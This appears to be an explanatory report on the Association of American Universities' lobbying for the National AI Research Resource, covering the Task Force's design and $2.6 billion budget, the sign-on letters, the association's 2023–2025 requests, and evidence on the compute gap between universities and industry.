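# The Association of American Universities and the National AI Research Resource

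## The association, the proposed resource and its price

The Association of American Universities (AAU) represents leading research universities in the United States and Canada. Founded in 1900 and based in Washington, it lobbies the federal government on research and higher education. One of its requests is for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared service that would give researchers and students computing power, data, models, software and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, has run a trial version since January 2024. A bill before Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would make the resource permanent.

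Most of the case for the NAIRR concerns compute, the processing power that people use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, and large technology companies have far more of it than university laboratories. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) is the plan for closing some of that gap. The NAIRR Task Force, a twelve-member federal advisory committee, wrote it and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

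### Who belongs to the AAU and how it lobbies

Georgetown University and the University of Alabama at Birmingham brought the association's membership to 73 on 29 October 2026, according to *2 New Members Join Association of American Universities* (Greenberg, 2026). Two members, McGill University and the University of Toronto, are Canadian, which leaves 71 in the United States. *Response to the White Paper* (Jester, Boroughs and Davidson, 2023), written to a senator on the AAU's behalf, gave the US number as 69.

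The AAU's members make up about 3 per cent of American four-year universities, by its own figures, and receive the majority of competitively awarded federal research funding, according to its *Who We Are*. Universities join by invitation. Under the AAU's *Membership Policy*, a standing committee compares universities on a set of indicators. The first is competitively won federal research money, averaged over ten years, followed by faculty awards, citations and books. Federal research spending is therefore the leading test for membership as well as a main subject of the AAU's lobbying. Members can also lose their place. Moody (2026), in *AAUP Urges AAU to Reject Nebraska*, covered the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's attempt to return after its expulsion in 2011.

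The association's president, Barbara Snyder, runs it, and the head of a member university chairs its board. Ronald Daniels of Johns Hopkins became chair in October 2026, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Girod concludes term in leadership role in nation's top organization* (2026).

One standard tool of associations like the AAU is the written comment, often in reply to a request for information (RFI), a public call by officials or legislators for views. Jester and colleagues, for example, wrote a letter in response to a white paper on AI from Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate committee for health, education and labor. They asked for more federal money for AI research at several agencies, without mentioning the NAIRR, and offered to assemble a roundtable of campus experts for committee members and staff. In March 2025 the AAU was more specific in comments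 to the White House, asking the administration to include support for public compute in its budget request for fiscal year 2026.

The AAU can also endorse a particular bill or join a sign-on letter, which carries the names of many organizations. The archived Wikipedia article *Association of American Universities* also describes two AAU meetings a year in Washington, closed to the press, where government officials often speak. If the AAU takes a position in any of these ways, that does not necessarily mean that Georgetown or Toronto has taken it too, and a member university's endorsement of a bill does not commit the AAU.

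### Authorization and appropriation

AAU has asked Congress to "authorize and fully fund" the NAIRR. Congress usually authorizes and funds programmes in separate laws, written by separate committees. An authorization creates a programme or permits spending on it, and often specifies an amount. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one fiscal year.

Congress can therefore pass a law without funding it. The NAIRR Task Force attached a draft bill to its report, and in the last section $440 million is "authorized to be appropriated" for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028. If Congress had passed that text unchanged, the NSF would have been required to set up the NAIRR within twelve months but would have received no new money to do it. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress appropriated money to speed up the development of advanced computing but only authorized the investments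 meant to bring more people into science and engineering.

An agency with a broad mandate and a general budget can also start a programme that no statute mentions, provided that the work falls within its existing powers. The NSF did this with the NAIRR pilot, which followed an executive order by President Biden. In 2026, MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* described the pilot as still "without permanent status". Such a programme can start quickly, but the next administration can easily stop it because no law requires keeping it. An authorization would remove that weakness, though the programme would still have to compete for money each year.

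### From a research cloud to a Task Force

In 2020, before the resource had its current name, Stanford University and other research universities called for a national research cloud, meaning publicly funded computing and data that academics across the country could use over the network. A group of prominent universities also backed a bill in both chambers of Congress to have experts plan one, according to MeriTalk SLG's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act*. Congress included this planning in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorization. The Act set up a Task Force to study whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable and to propose a roadmap, but did not create the resource itself.

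The NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched the NAIRR Task Force on 10 June 2021, with equal numbers of members from universities, government and private organizations. The academic members came from Stanford, New York University, the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin, all of which are AAU members. Over eighteen months the task force held eleven public meetings and issued two requests for information, which received 84 responses in 2021 and 24 in 2022.

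The AAU is on neither list of respondents, but several of its members are. Carnegie Mellon, Indiana and Florida answered the first request, centres at Arizona and Southern California answered the second, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI answered both. The association may have expressed its views in other ways, but the public record of the design stage shows individual universities acting for themselves. The Task Force issued an interim report in May 2022 and its final report in January 2023.

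### How the resource would work

Under the plan, the resource would be open to US-based researchers, teachers and students at universities and colleges, non-profit organizations, government agencies, federally funded research centres, and small firms that already hold a federal research grant. Researchers at larger companies would have only limited access, for work in the public interest. Academic users would have priority, with particular attention to underserved communities. This makes the AAU a slightly awkward advocate, since the Task Force counted "well-resourced universities" among the places that already have access to compute, and many AAU members fit that description.

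The Task Force proposed that the NAIRR be a federation, in which separate providers keep control of their own equipment but follow common rules, so that a user can reach all of it through one portal and one login. University computing centres, national laboratories and commercial cloud companies would compete for awards to supply computing, data or training. The mature federation would have at least eighteen providers.

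A majority of the Task Force chose the NSF as the NAIRR's administrative home. The members did not want one agency to set the direction alone, because they expected it to favour its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies support. An interagency Steering Committee of officials at about the level of deputy or assistant secretary would therefore set strategy. A Program Management Office of eight to ten federal staff would carry out the committee's decisions and hold the contract with an independent, non-governmental Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would run the portal, write the access rules, support users and coordinate the providers. Research universities could form part of it, so an AAU member might use the NAIRR, sell services to it and help to manage it. This is presumably why the Task Force asked for care over conflicts of interest on the advisory boards and for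 an outside evaluator.

A lecturer could use a short form to request about $1,000 worth of computing time for one class and would hear back within two weeks. A peer-review panel would meet every quarter to consider larger projects. Federal agencies could also include computing credits in their research grants, and users could pay for computing time beyond the free allocation.

The system would have two zones with different levels of security. NAIRR-Open would hold open data, follow open-science practices, and prioritize ease of use. NAIRR-Secure would hold material such as health records and confidential government statistics, with stricter controls and access for vetted users. The Task Force expected the secure zone to open later because the legal work takes longer.

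The building would go in four phases:

1. Congress authorizes and funds the NAIRR, and the government selects the Operating Entity. This takes twelve months.
2. The Operating Entity hires staff, writes policies and signs up the first providers.
3. Users get a first working service nine months after the Operating Entity's award, or 21 months from the start.
4. The system reaches its steady state by the fourth year and renews its equipment from then on.

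Alongside these phases, the Task Force offered the option of a pilot. The government would pay for extra use of existing machines and data so that researchers could start early, and would wind the pilot down once the full NAIRR was running. Under the plan, Congress would have authorized and funded the full resource before the pilot began, but the actual pilot began before Congress had done so.

### Capacity and capability

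The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to provide both capacity and capability. Capacity is the ability to support many users at once, most of them with modest jobs. Capability is the ability to train the most demanding models, which requires a large number of chips working together on a single task. Many small clusters in separate departments would provide plenty of capacity but almost no capability.

For capability, the NAIRR Task Force asked for at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns from data. For capacity, it set a first goal of 48 to 60 million hours a year on computers with four graphics processors (GPUs) each. That would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours apiece, or give 25,000 people the same allowance and let up to 40 teams a year work on a problem the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

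In these two options, 40 large projects take the place of 25,000 ordinary users, so one large project uses as much computing time as 625 ordinary users. The ratio is the same at the NAIRR's full size, which the Task Force put at three times the first goal: 150,000 users, or 75,000 users and 120 large projects. The managers of a NAIRR would therefore have to choose each year how many ordinary users to give up for large projects. The size of a large project is also based on GPT-3, a 2020 model that frontier models have long since outgrown. A NAIRR that aimed to keep up with them would have to give up many more users for each large project, or would need a bigger budget.

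### Working through the price

Most of the money would go to the providers. The Task Force planned to bring in a new group of them every two years, and each group would cost $750 million and serve for six years. Three groups would cost $2.25 billion over the first six years, or $375 million a year. The summary of the report adds $55 million to $65 million a year for the Operating Entity and $5 million a year for outside evaluation, for a total of $435 million to $445 million a year. The budget chapter uses the midpoint, $440 million, and adds $10 million in the first year to set up the portal and the data services.

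| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The arithmetic is correct, though the Task Force gave the last figure as about $2.6 billion. The draft bill leaves out the extra start-up money and authorizes a flat $440 million a year, the figure the AAU later quotes.

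The Task Force expected about 45 per cent of a typical six-year award to go on acquiring equipment and 55 per cent on running it. If every award followed that split, only about $1 billion of the $2.6 billion would go on hardware. The $440 million is better read as an ongoing cost, because the first group of providers reaches the end of its term after year six and the next $750 million then falls due.

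These figures rest on a rough estimate of need. The Task Force took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, adjusted it for researchers' unmet requests for computing time, and arrived at just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve some 42,000 people, far short of the 150,000 in the plan for full capacity. Cheaper hardware and light use by students may account for part of the difference, but the budget chapter contains no calculation that connects the two numbers. The $2.6 billion is therefore an informed estimate of scale rather than the known cost of serving a known number of researchers.

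The Task Force wanted Congress to give the NSF about $65 million a year for the Operating Entity and evaluation, and to give the other $375 million directly to the agencies that would pay for providers. Congress funds those agencies through several spending bills. One authorization could cover the whole NAIRR, but full funding would depend on several appropriations coming through in the same year. A shortfall in any of them would leave the portal in place but with fewer resources available through it.

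All the figures are in 2022 dollars and do not account for inflation or falling GPU prices. A request for $440 million in a later year is therefore smaller in real terms than the original, and the amount of computing it would buy depends on chip prices at the time.

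## What the association has asked for, and what its members signed

Universities were lobbying for a national AI resource years before the AAU published a request for one. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) worked with 22 leading computer science universities in the 2020 campaign for the bill that set up the Task Force, according to HAI's *National Research Cloud*. Universities could back that bill without agreeing on what the resource should cost or who should run it, because the Task Force would work that out.

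The Task Force released its final report on 24 January 2023 (White House, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, 2023). By May, universities and non-profit groups were pressing Congress to act on it, and Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Martin Heinrich were preparing bills, according to Axios' *Universities and nonprofits press Congress* (2023). Academics feared that profit alone would steer AI research if companies did most of it. Russell Wald, then director of policy at the Stanford institute, told Axios that the key question was who had a seat at the table.

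### The two sign-on letters

On 19 July 2023, six technology companies and 15 universities or university systems wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The AAU did not sign, but 13 of the universities were AAU members, including Princeton, Stanford, Michigan and Yale.

The signatories endorsed the Task Force's recommendations and asked Congress to introduce and pass legislation that reflected them. They were not endorsing the CREATE AI Act, since they were still asking for a bill. They gave no dollar figure, though endorsing the recommendations comes close to endorsing their cost. Some signatories had a commercial interest, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing and could hope to supply the NAIRR.

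A second letter followed on 18 November 2024, about six weeks before the congressional session ended. This time the signatories named the bill, urging Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act by the end of the year and to provide the necessary funding, again without giving a figure. They described passage as only one step towards a full NAIRR. Kantrowitz, in *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*, counted 78 signatories. Of these, 27 were companies or non-profit groups, and 51 were universities, university systems or, in one case, an engineering school.

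Thirty-three AAU members signed the second letter in their own names, just under half of the 69 in the United States at the time. The engineering school of another member, Case Western Reserve, also signed. Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and Yale signed in 2023 but not in 2024, and Harvard and MIT signed neither letter. A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, because a university may not have been asked in time, but the gaps mean that the list doesn't establish the position of the whole membership. The signatories also included universities outside the AAU, such as Portland State, Southern Oregon and several California State campuses, which have more to gain from shared computing than Stanford does.

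The AAU did not sign the second letter either. No other general higher education association did, so the organizers may have been collecting the names of individual institutions.

### What the AAU published in 2023 and 2024

Two months after the first letter, the AAU sent Senator Cassidy its memo on AI. Jester and colleagues explained that the association was still asking its members how they used and studied AI and what rules they were considering for staff and students. They wanted research at the NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Defense, including work on ethics, intellectual property and social effects. The NAIRR would have fitted that request, and 13 members had just asked Congress for it. However, Cassidy's white paper was about health, education and labor, and the CREATE AI Act went to the Senate's commerce committee. The memo is therefore better evidence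 of how early the AAU was in forming its views on AI than of its view of the NAIRR.

The AAU's newsletter *Leading Research Universities Report, January 30, 2023* came out six days after the Task Force's report but did not cover it. The issue did cover an agreement between the NSF and the Department of Energy on AI and other fields. *Leading Research Universities Report, November 6, 2023* reported that President Biden had ordered the NSF to launch a NAIRR pilot, but the AAU took no position on the order there.

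The NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 to meet the order's 90-day deadline. Five days later, *Leading Research Universities Report, January 29, 2024* carried an AI story about Arizona State University's deal with OpenAI for access to ChatGPT, but did not mention the pilot. *Leading Research Universities Report, February 12, 2024* covered a new national semiconductor centre backed by at least $5 billion, and also left out the pilot. These omissions suggest that the NAIRR was not yet a priority for the AAU, even though some of its members were lobbying hard for it at the time. They are not a sign of hostility, since a newsletter is a digest and not a policy statement.

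### Three requests in 2025

The AAU became much more specific on 15 March 2025, when it answered the Trump administration's call for views on a planned AI Action Plan. Hourihan (2025), the association's associate vice president for government relations and public policy, wrote *Comments in response to 90 FR 9088, Request for Information* after discussions with members' senior research officers. He asked the administration to expand support for the NAIRR in the president's fiscal year 2026 budget request and to put authorizing legislation on its agenda in Congress. The budget request alone would have had limited force, because Congress can ignore it.

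Hourihan named no amount, and named no bill because the 2023 bill had lapsed with the previous Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it only after the AAU had sent its comments, as the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) records.

In May 2025 Senators Heinrich and Mike Rounds invited ideas for their American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make scientific advances ten times faster by 2030, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. The AAU replied that the "single best way" for Congress to support cyberinfrastructure (the computers, data and software that researchers share) for AI-enabled science was to authorize and fully fund the NAIRR. It also adopted the Task Force's figure of $440 million a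 year and called it good value.

By "single best way," the AAU meant the best way to provide computing, not the best way to support science. In mid-2025, Hourihan's *Eight Ways Congress Can Help U.S. Researchers Drive AI-Powered Scientific Breakthroughs* turned the reply into a list for a wider audience. The NAIRR came third, after a plea not to cut the science budget and a request for money for AI research itself.

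Hourihan also wrote of a "broad national consensus" that the NAIRR is critically important. The range of companies and universities that signed the 2024 letter gives this claim some support, but agreeing that the NAIRR is useful doesn't mean agreeing to pay for it. Axios noted in 2023 that Republicans were hesitant about new spending, and two years later the AAU was still asking Congress for both the law and the money.

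The third request went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ways to speed up American science. The AAU's reply is undated, but Agarwal wrote in *AAU Outlines Priorities for Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* that the association submitted it "last December". That must be December 2025, because the reply refers to the finished AI Action Plan, which the White House was still writing when Hourihan's article appeared.

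By December the AAU's tone had changed. It applauded the administration for supporting AI-enabled science through the NAIRR pilot and the Genesis Mission, another federal programme. It asked the White House to "fully fund" the NAIRR and repeated the $440 million figure, but did not ask for authorizing legislation. The omission may only be shorthand, but the AAU had included legislation in its March comments to the same administration. The December request is therefore stronger than the March one on funding but weaker on making the NAIRR permanent.

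Agarwal made the request even less clear by summarizing it as full funding for the "NAIRR pilot" at the Task Force's recommended level. The Task Force recommended that sum for the complete resource. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that the AAU wanted a much bigger pilot rather than the permanent service.

### The NAIRR among the AAU's other requests

In each of the three documents, the NAIRR takes up a paragraph or so of a much longer list. The most closely related item is money for existing computing centres. Hourihan named the centres at Purdue and the University of Texas at Austin, both AAU members, and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The AAU wants Congress to keep funding such centres through the NSF, the NIH and the Department of Energy. The request is partly self-interested, but it also follows from the design of the NAIRR, which is a federation and can only share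 the machines its members run. Congress would therefore gain little by paying for the NAIRR with money taken from those centres.

The AAU has also asked the government to assess what computing and data storage the country already has and where the gaps are. That request is slightly at odds with the association's confidence in the $440 million price of the NAIRR, since the association is still asking the government to find out how much computing researchers need.

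The AAU's main request on data is support for the National Secure Data Service, an NSF-backed project that would make it easier for researchers to find and link federal records, many of them sensitive. The AAU also proposed teams of outside experts to look for valuable scientific datasets and prepare them for use with AI. Some of this overlaps with the secure zone the Task Force planned for the NAIRR, but the AAU presents the two as separate projects and does not explain how they would fit together.

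The association wants fellowships, AI courses designed for each scientific discipline, and placements that let students and researchers move between universities and companies. In March 2025 Hourihan also asked the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to process visas for foreign AI researchers faster. The two later replies do not repeat this request in their sections on AI, but the AAU joined other associations in asking the secretary of state to exempt student visas from a travel ban, in a letter on its *Letters* page.

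All of this depends on the general science budget. In its *FY26 Priorities Letter*, the AAU asked the committees that write spending bills for strong funding across the main research agencies. Hourihan called mid-2025 "a terrible time" to weaken American science and blamed the Trump administration's proposed cuts. In December the AAU praised the administration's AI programmes but objected to its proposed cuts elsewhere and to an August executive order that, in the association's view, would let political appointees override scientific review of grants.

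The NAIRR could compete with these other priorities. If Congress gave the NSF $440 million for the resource without raising the agency's total budget, the money would have to come out of research grants, many of which go to AAU members. The AAU asked for "new funding" for automated laboratories and "new appropriations" for research into efficient data centres, but used neither phrase for the NAIRR. Its opposition to cuts implies that it wants the money on top of existing budgets. It has not published a position on what Congress should do if that is impossible.

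### Discovery and competition

The AAU argues for the NAIRR mostly by pointing to the uses of AI in other sciences. Its examples include the detection of Alzheimer's disease, genomics, the design of new materials, astronomy, and computer models of farms. In the March comments, Hourihan compared the computing network he wanted with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the government built with universities in the 1960s. The new network would include company data centres and Energy Department supercomputers as well as universities. In its reply to the senators, the AAU also argued that AI-enabled science could raise economic growth so much that $440 million a year would be cheap. That would be true if the gains were close to what the association hopes, but it did not estimate how much of the growth would depend on the NAIRR.

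In March, Hourihan described a massive gap in compute between universities and industry, but conceded that many scientific models need far less computing power than the leading commercial ones. The association later used this to argue for the NAIRR, saying that companies may neglect small, specialized and energy-efficient models. In the Task Force's terms, this is an argument for capacity, and a much weaker one for the large supercomputer that the AAU's $440 million would also help to buy.

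Competition with other countries, above all China, is the other main theme. Hourihan wrote of American "dominance" in AI-enabled science when addressing the administration, and he warned in the article on the eight recommendations that China was advancing rapidly. In its issue briefs, the association makes the same argument for science funding in general, warning that leadership in AI and quantum computing is shifting to China. The companies and universities that signed the two letters also used this argument, but they added that more institutions should have the means to study AI so that research could inform decisions about how people develop and use it. The AAU makes little use of this second argument in its requests for the NAIRR.

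The AAU's documents discuss safety as a subject for research. Hourihan wanted Congress to fund basic work that would make AI safer, more reliable and easier to explain, and in March he asked for more testing and validation of scientific models. The AAU presents this work mainly as a way to give scientists tools they can trust. It has not argued that universities need the NAIRR to check the safety of commercial systems, although researchers could use it for that.

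### A resource, a bill and a budget

The AAU and the signatories of the two letters have supported different combinations of three things: the NAIRR itself, a particular bill in Congress, and a particular amount of government spending.

| | Legislation | Money |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 letter | A bill based on the Task Force's report | Necessary investment, no figure |
| November 2024 letter | The CREATE AI Act | Necessary funding, no figure |
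| AAU, March 2025 | Authorizing legislation, no bill named | More in the 2026 budget request, no figure |
| AAU, mid-2025 | Authorization, no bill named | $440 million a year |
| AAU, December 2025 | No request | $440 million a year |

The members that signed in 2024 are thus committed to the CREATE AI Act, but not to a level of funding for it. The AAU itself is committed to funding of $440 million a year without backing a particular bill. The difference could matter if Congress amended the Act. The AAU could support a rival bill without contradicting itself, but would find it harder to welcome a law that provided much less money.

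The AAU backs other bills by name. In 2024 it welcomed the Spectrum and National Security Act because it would send some revenue to the NSF, and in 2025 it wrote in support of bills on small-business research and on patents. Hourihan's article mentions the AI Grand Challenges Act, a bill by Heinrich, Rounds and Senator Cory Booker, as a model for research funding. All three senators also sponsor the CREATE AI Act, which the article leaves out. Academic associations are not generally reluctant to support the CREATE AI Act. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments among others, joined a coalition letter from TechNet (2024), a lobby group for technology companies, that urged Congress to pass it.

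A 2024 lobbying disclosure for the AAU lists the CREATE AI Act among science issues, along with the annual defence bill and "Potential Legislation on AI". Lobbyists in Washington must disclose which bills they work on, but not which side they take. The same list includes the DETERRENT Act, a bill on universities' foreign ties, and the AAU criticized a later version of that bill in a joint letter. The entry therefore shows that the association worked on the CREATE AI Act and probably cared about the outcome, but not that it endorsed the bill.

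The AAU's documented position is that it supports authorizing legislation in general and full funding at the level the Task Force recommended. In its letters and newsletters from 2023 to 2026, the association is not known to have endorsed the Task Force's report as a whole, welcomed the pilot when it launched, or backed the CREATE AI Act by name.

The lists of supporters that the bill's sponsors and committees published in 2026 do not change this. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich named six supporters of the Senate bill, including only one university, Indiana, which is an AAU member. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists three endorsers, all technology or engineering groups. The AAU is on neither list, but Stanford, which has campaigned for the resource since 2020, is also missing from both, so absence from lists this short means very little.

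## The argument from the compute gap

The AAU has never set out its case for the NAIRR as a formal argument, but the case depends on four premises:

1. Universities have far less compute than industry.
2. They do valuable work that companies neglect.
3. Shared public compute would let them do more of it.
4. The benefit would justify the cost, which the AAU puts at $440 million a year.

A critic can accept any of these and still reject the next, so each needs its own evidence.

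### The survey behind the AAU's claim

In March 2025 Hourihan told the White House that the "massive compute gap between universities and industry is well documented." His only source was *AI's computing gap*, Kudiabor's November 2024 news report in Nature on a survey of academic AI researchers. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) ran that survey from Brown University, an AAU member, over three weeks in April 2024 and described it in *$100K or 100 Days*. They recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and heard from 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world. About 60 per cent were PhD students. The questions covered which chips people could use, how many at once and for how long, their monthly cloud computing budget, their satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5, and the largest model they had trained from scratch.

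A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could keep four for weeks, or get eight to sixteen for days. Only 10 per cent had access to Nvidia's H100, the newest data-centre chip at the time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 or below, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no shared cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer graphics cards.

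Fifty volunteers are a small sample, and people who are short of chips have more reason to answer a survey about chips. The bigger problem for the AAU is that the survey covered only academics. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how little compute academics had and took it as given that companies had much more.

Khandelwal and colleagues' own experiments were also more encouraging than the AAU's wording suggests. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four GPUs could train it in 18 days with better software settings, using little more than a third of the original GPU time.

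### How large the gap is

Later measurements confirm a large gap, but its size depends on whether one compares all the chips each sector owns, the chips one researcher can use, or the ability to train the largest models.

Large technology companies have far more total compute than universities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on more than 500 machines worldwide, found that the share belonging to governments and universities had shrunk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Kantrowitz compared Stanford's 300 GPUs with the 1.8 million that Microsoft expected to have, a ratio of 6,000 to one. Such totals exaggerate the difference in research capacity, because Microsoft also rents its chips to customers.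 Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably still does not go to frontier AI.

The difference per researcher looks much smaller, at least among those who publish. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar systems. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same as in the Brown survey. GPU use did not differ significantly between papers from universities and papers from companies, although the institutions with the most computing power were mostly companies.

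These figures are incomplete. Only about 17 per cent of the papers stated how many GPUs the researchers had used. When Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers with their authors, 46 per cent reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. A study of papers also cannot count the experiments that matter most to the AAU's argument, those that researchers never tried because they lacked the chips. Still, an older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a gap. Academics reported levels of use similar to those of industry researchers, but they spent less money on compute and more often said their needs were growing faster than their access.

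Universities have almost stopped building leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 (91.6 per cent), universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list is not a census. The count also measures output rather than compute, and companies have advantages besides compute, such as data and staff.

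But cost is clearly part of the explanation. Stanford HAI estimates that Google's first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, cost less than $1,000 in 2017. By 2023, Google was spending almost $200 million on computing for one model, Gemini Ultra. That is nearly half of the NAIRR's proposed annual budget.

The NAIRR would not close this last gap. At full size, the Task Force's plan would allow up to 120 projects a year on the scale of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. All 120 projects together would use less than a tenth of the computation that trained Grok 4. Newer chips would allow more computation than the Task Force planned for, but the largest models have kept growing too.

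### Work that companies neglect

The AAU does not want universities to build chatbots like Grok, and Hourihan conceded that many scientific models may need less compute. A model that classifies galaxies or predicts the strength of an alloy has a much narrower use than a chatbot, and is usually trained on much less data. The AAU thinks companies may neglect such models.

This is partly true, but companies do invest in some science. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, the best-known specialized model in biology. Scientists are also starting to use general commercial models in their everyday work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged the use of large language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialized tools like AlphaFold. The AAU's argument is stronger for subjects with no obvious market than for fields like drug discovery,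 where companies have plenty of reason to invest.

The argument is also stronger for research that makes AI easier to check. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for only four. Without the code, outsiders cannot reproduce the models, and companies have little commercial reason to help. Brookings makes a similar case for giving academics computing power, data and access to audit the most consequential industry systems. More compute would help academics do research that others can reproduce, but it would not give them access to closed models.

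Khandelwal and colleagues think academic laboratories are the ideal place for careful follow-up studies, and they give research on CLIP as an example. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images to text, researchers credited much of its success to one feature of its training. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that this feature mattered less than they had thought. However, the researchers who ran those experiments worked at Google, so the example is better evidence that such work is valuable than that companies will not do it.

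### Enough compute for the work

If many scientific models are small, the sensible goal for the NAIRR is useful access rather than parity with companies. Useful access means having enough compute to finish a worthwhile experiment in a reasonable time, even if companies have much more. Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates of training times show how much a modest improvement can help. The table gives the days needed to train three sizes of the Pythia model on each machine, along with the machine's price in 2024.

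| | Four A100 GPUs ($85,000) | Eight A100 GPUs ($160,000) | Four H100 GPUs ($130,000) | Eight H100 GPUs ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 18 days | 9 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 71 days | 35 days | 31 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 170 days | 77 days | 69 days | 32 days |

The largest of these models would take almost six months to train on four A100s, a fairly typical allowance for a university researcher. Few doctoral students could spend that long on one run, let alone repeat it with one setting changed. Eight H100s would cut the time to a month. That is a trivial number of chips for a technology company, but most academics in the 2024 survey could not get them. Connections between machines also matter, because 41 per cent of respondents could not spread a job over more than one.

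Most AI research needs less computing power than this. In Hao and colleagues' collection, 49 per cent of papers were about running finished models and 36 per cent were about adapting them. Only the 13 per cent about training a model from scratch used significantly more GPUs than the rest. A shorter queue would therefore help many researchers more than a bigger machine would.

Some researchers would notice little difference if they had more compute. *Resource Democratization*, which draws on the same survey as CSET's report, examines whether compute is what holds AI research back. The more than 500 researchers who responded worried more about talent and data than about compute, and answers differed little between universities and companies. In an AIhub article, the survey team said they had expected compute to be the top concern and were surprised that it wasn't. The survey is several years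 old, and models have become much more expensive since, so the answers might be different now. Even then, the researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about it.

Hao and colleagues' evidence on results is also mixed. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total computing power correlated more strongly, but richer institutions also have better-known researchers and wider networks, so computing power may not be the cause. Papers accepted at one leading conference used somewhat more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two groups were very similar overall. Public compute would probably help a minority of researchers a great deal and most of the others a little, so who gets it matters as much as the total amount.

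### A fixed budget in a growing industry

Industry's compute is growing so fast that a fixed public budget might soon seem pointless. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of new AI chips had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the computing power that industry adds each year would grow about sixfold in the two years between one group of NAIRR providers and the next, while the NAIRR's budget stayed the same.

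Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on compute in 2023, the year of the Task Force's final report, according to Epoch AI. The Task Force wanted almost exactly that much for the NAIRR each year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The $750 million meant to last one group of NAIRR providers six years would cover about a week of that spending.

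This comparison rules out parity as a goal, but it does not show that the $750 million would be wasted. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving millions of customers, which a materials scientist does not need to do. A better test is how much computing power the money would buy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Anthropic and Amazon's slightly larger site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At the same rates, the roughly $340 million of the total meant for equipment would buy the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s.

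Six thousand H100s are less than 1 per cent of New Carlisle, but 20 times Kantrowitz's figure for Stanford's GPUs and enough for 1,500 projects to use four each at once. The real number could be lower, because a public buyer would not get the discounts of a company building on that scale. A system of this size could still help the researchers in the Brown survey a great deal without changing the balance between universities and industry.

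Falling prices also stretch a fixed budget. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, was falling 5 to 10 times a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 900 times, depending on the level. But these figures are for running finished models, so they help a biologist who wants a model to read a million records much more than a computer scientist who wants to train one. The NAIRR could therefore keep up with scientists' use of AI more easily than with research on how to build it.

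### Dependence on the cloud companies

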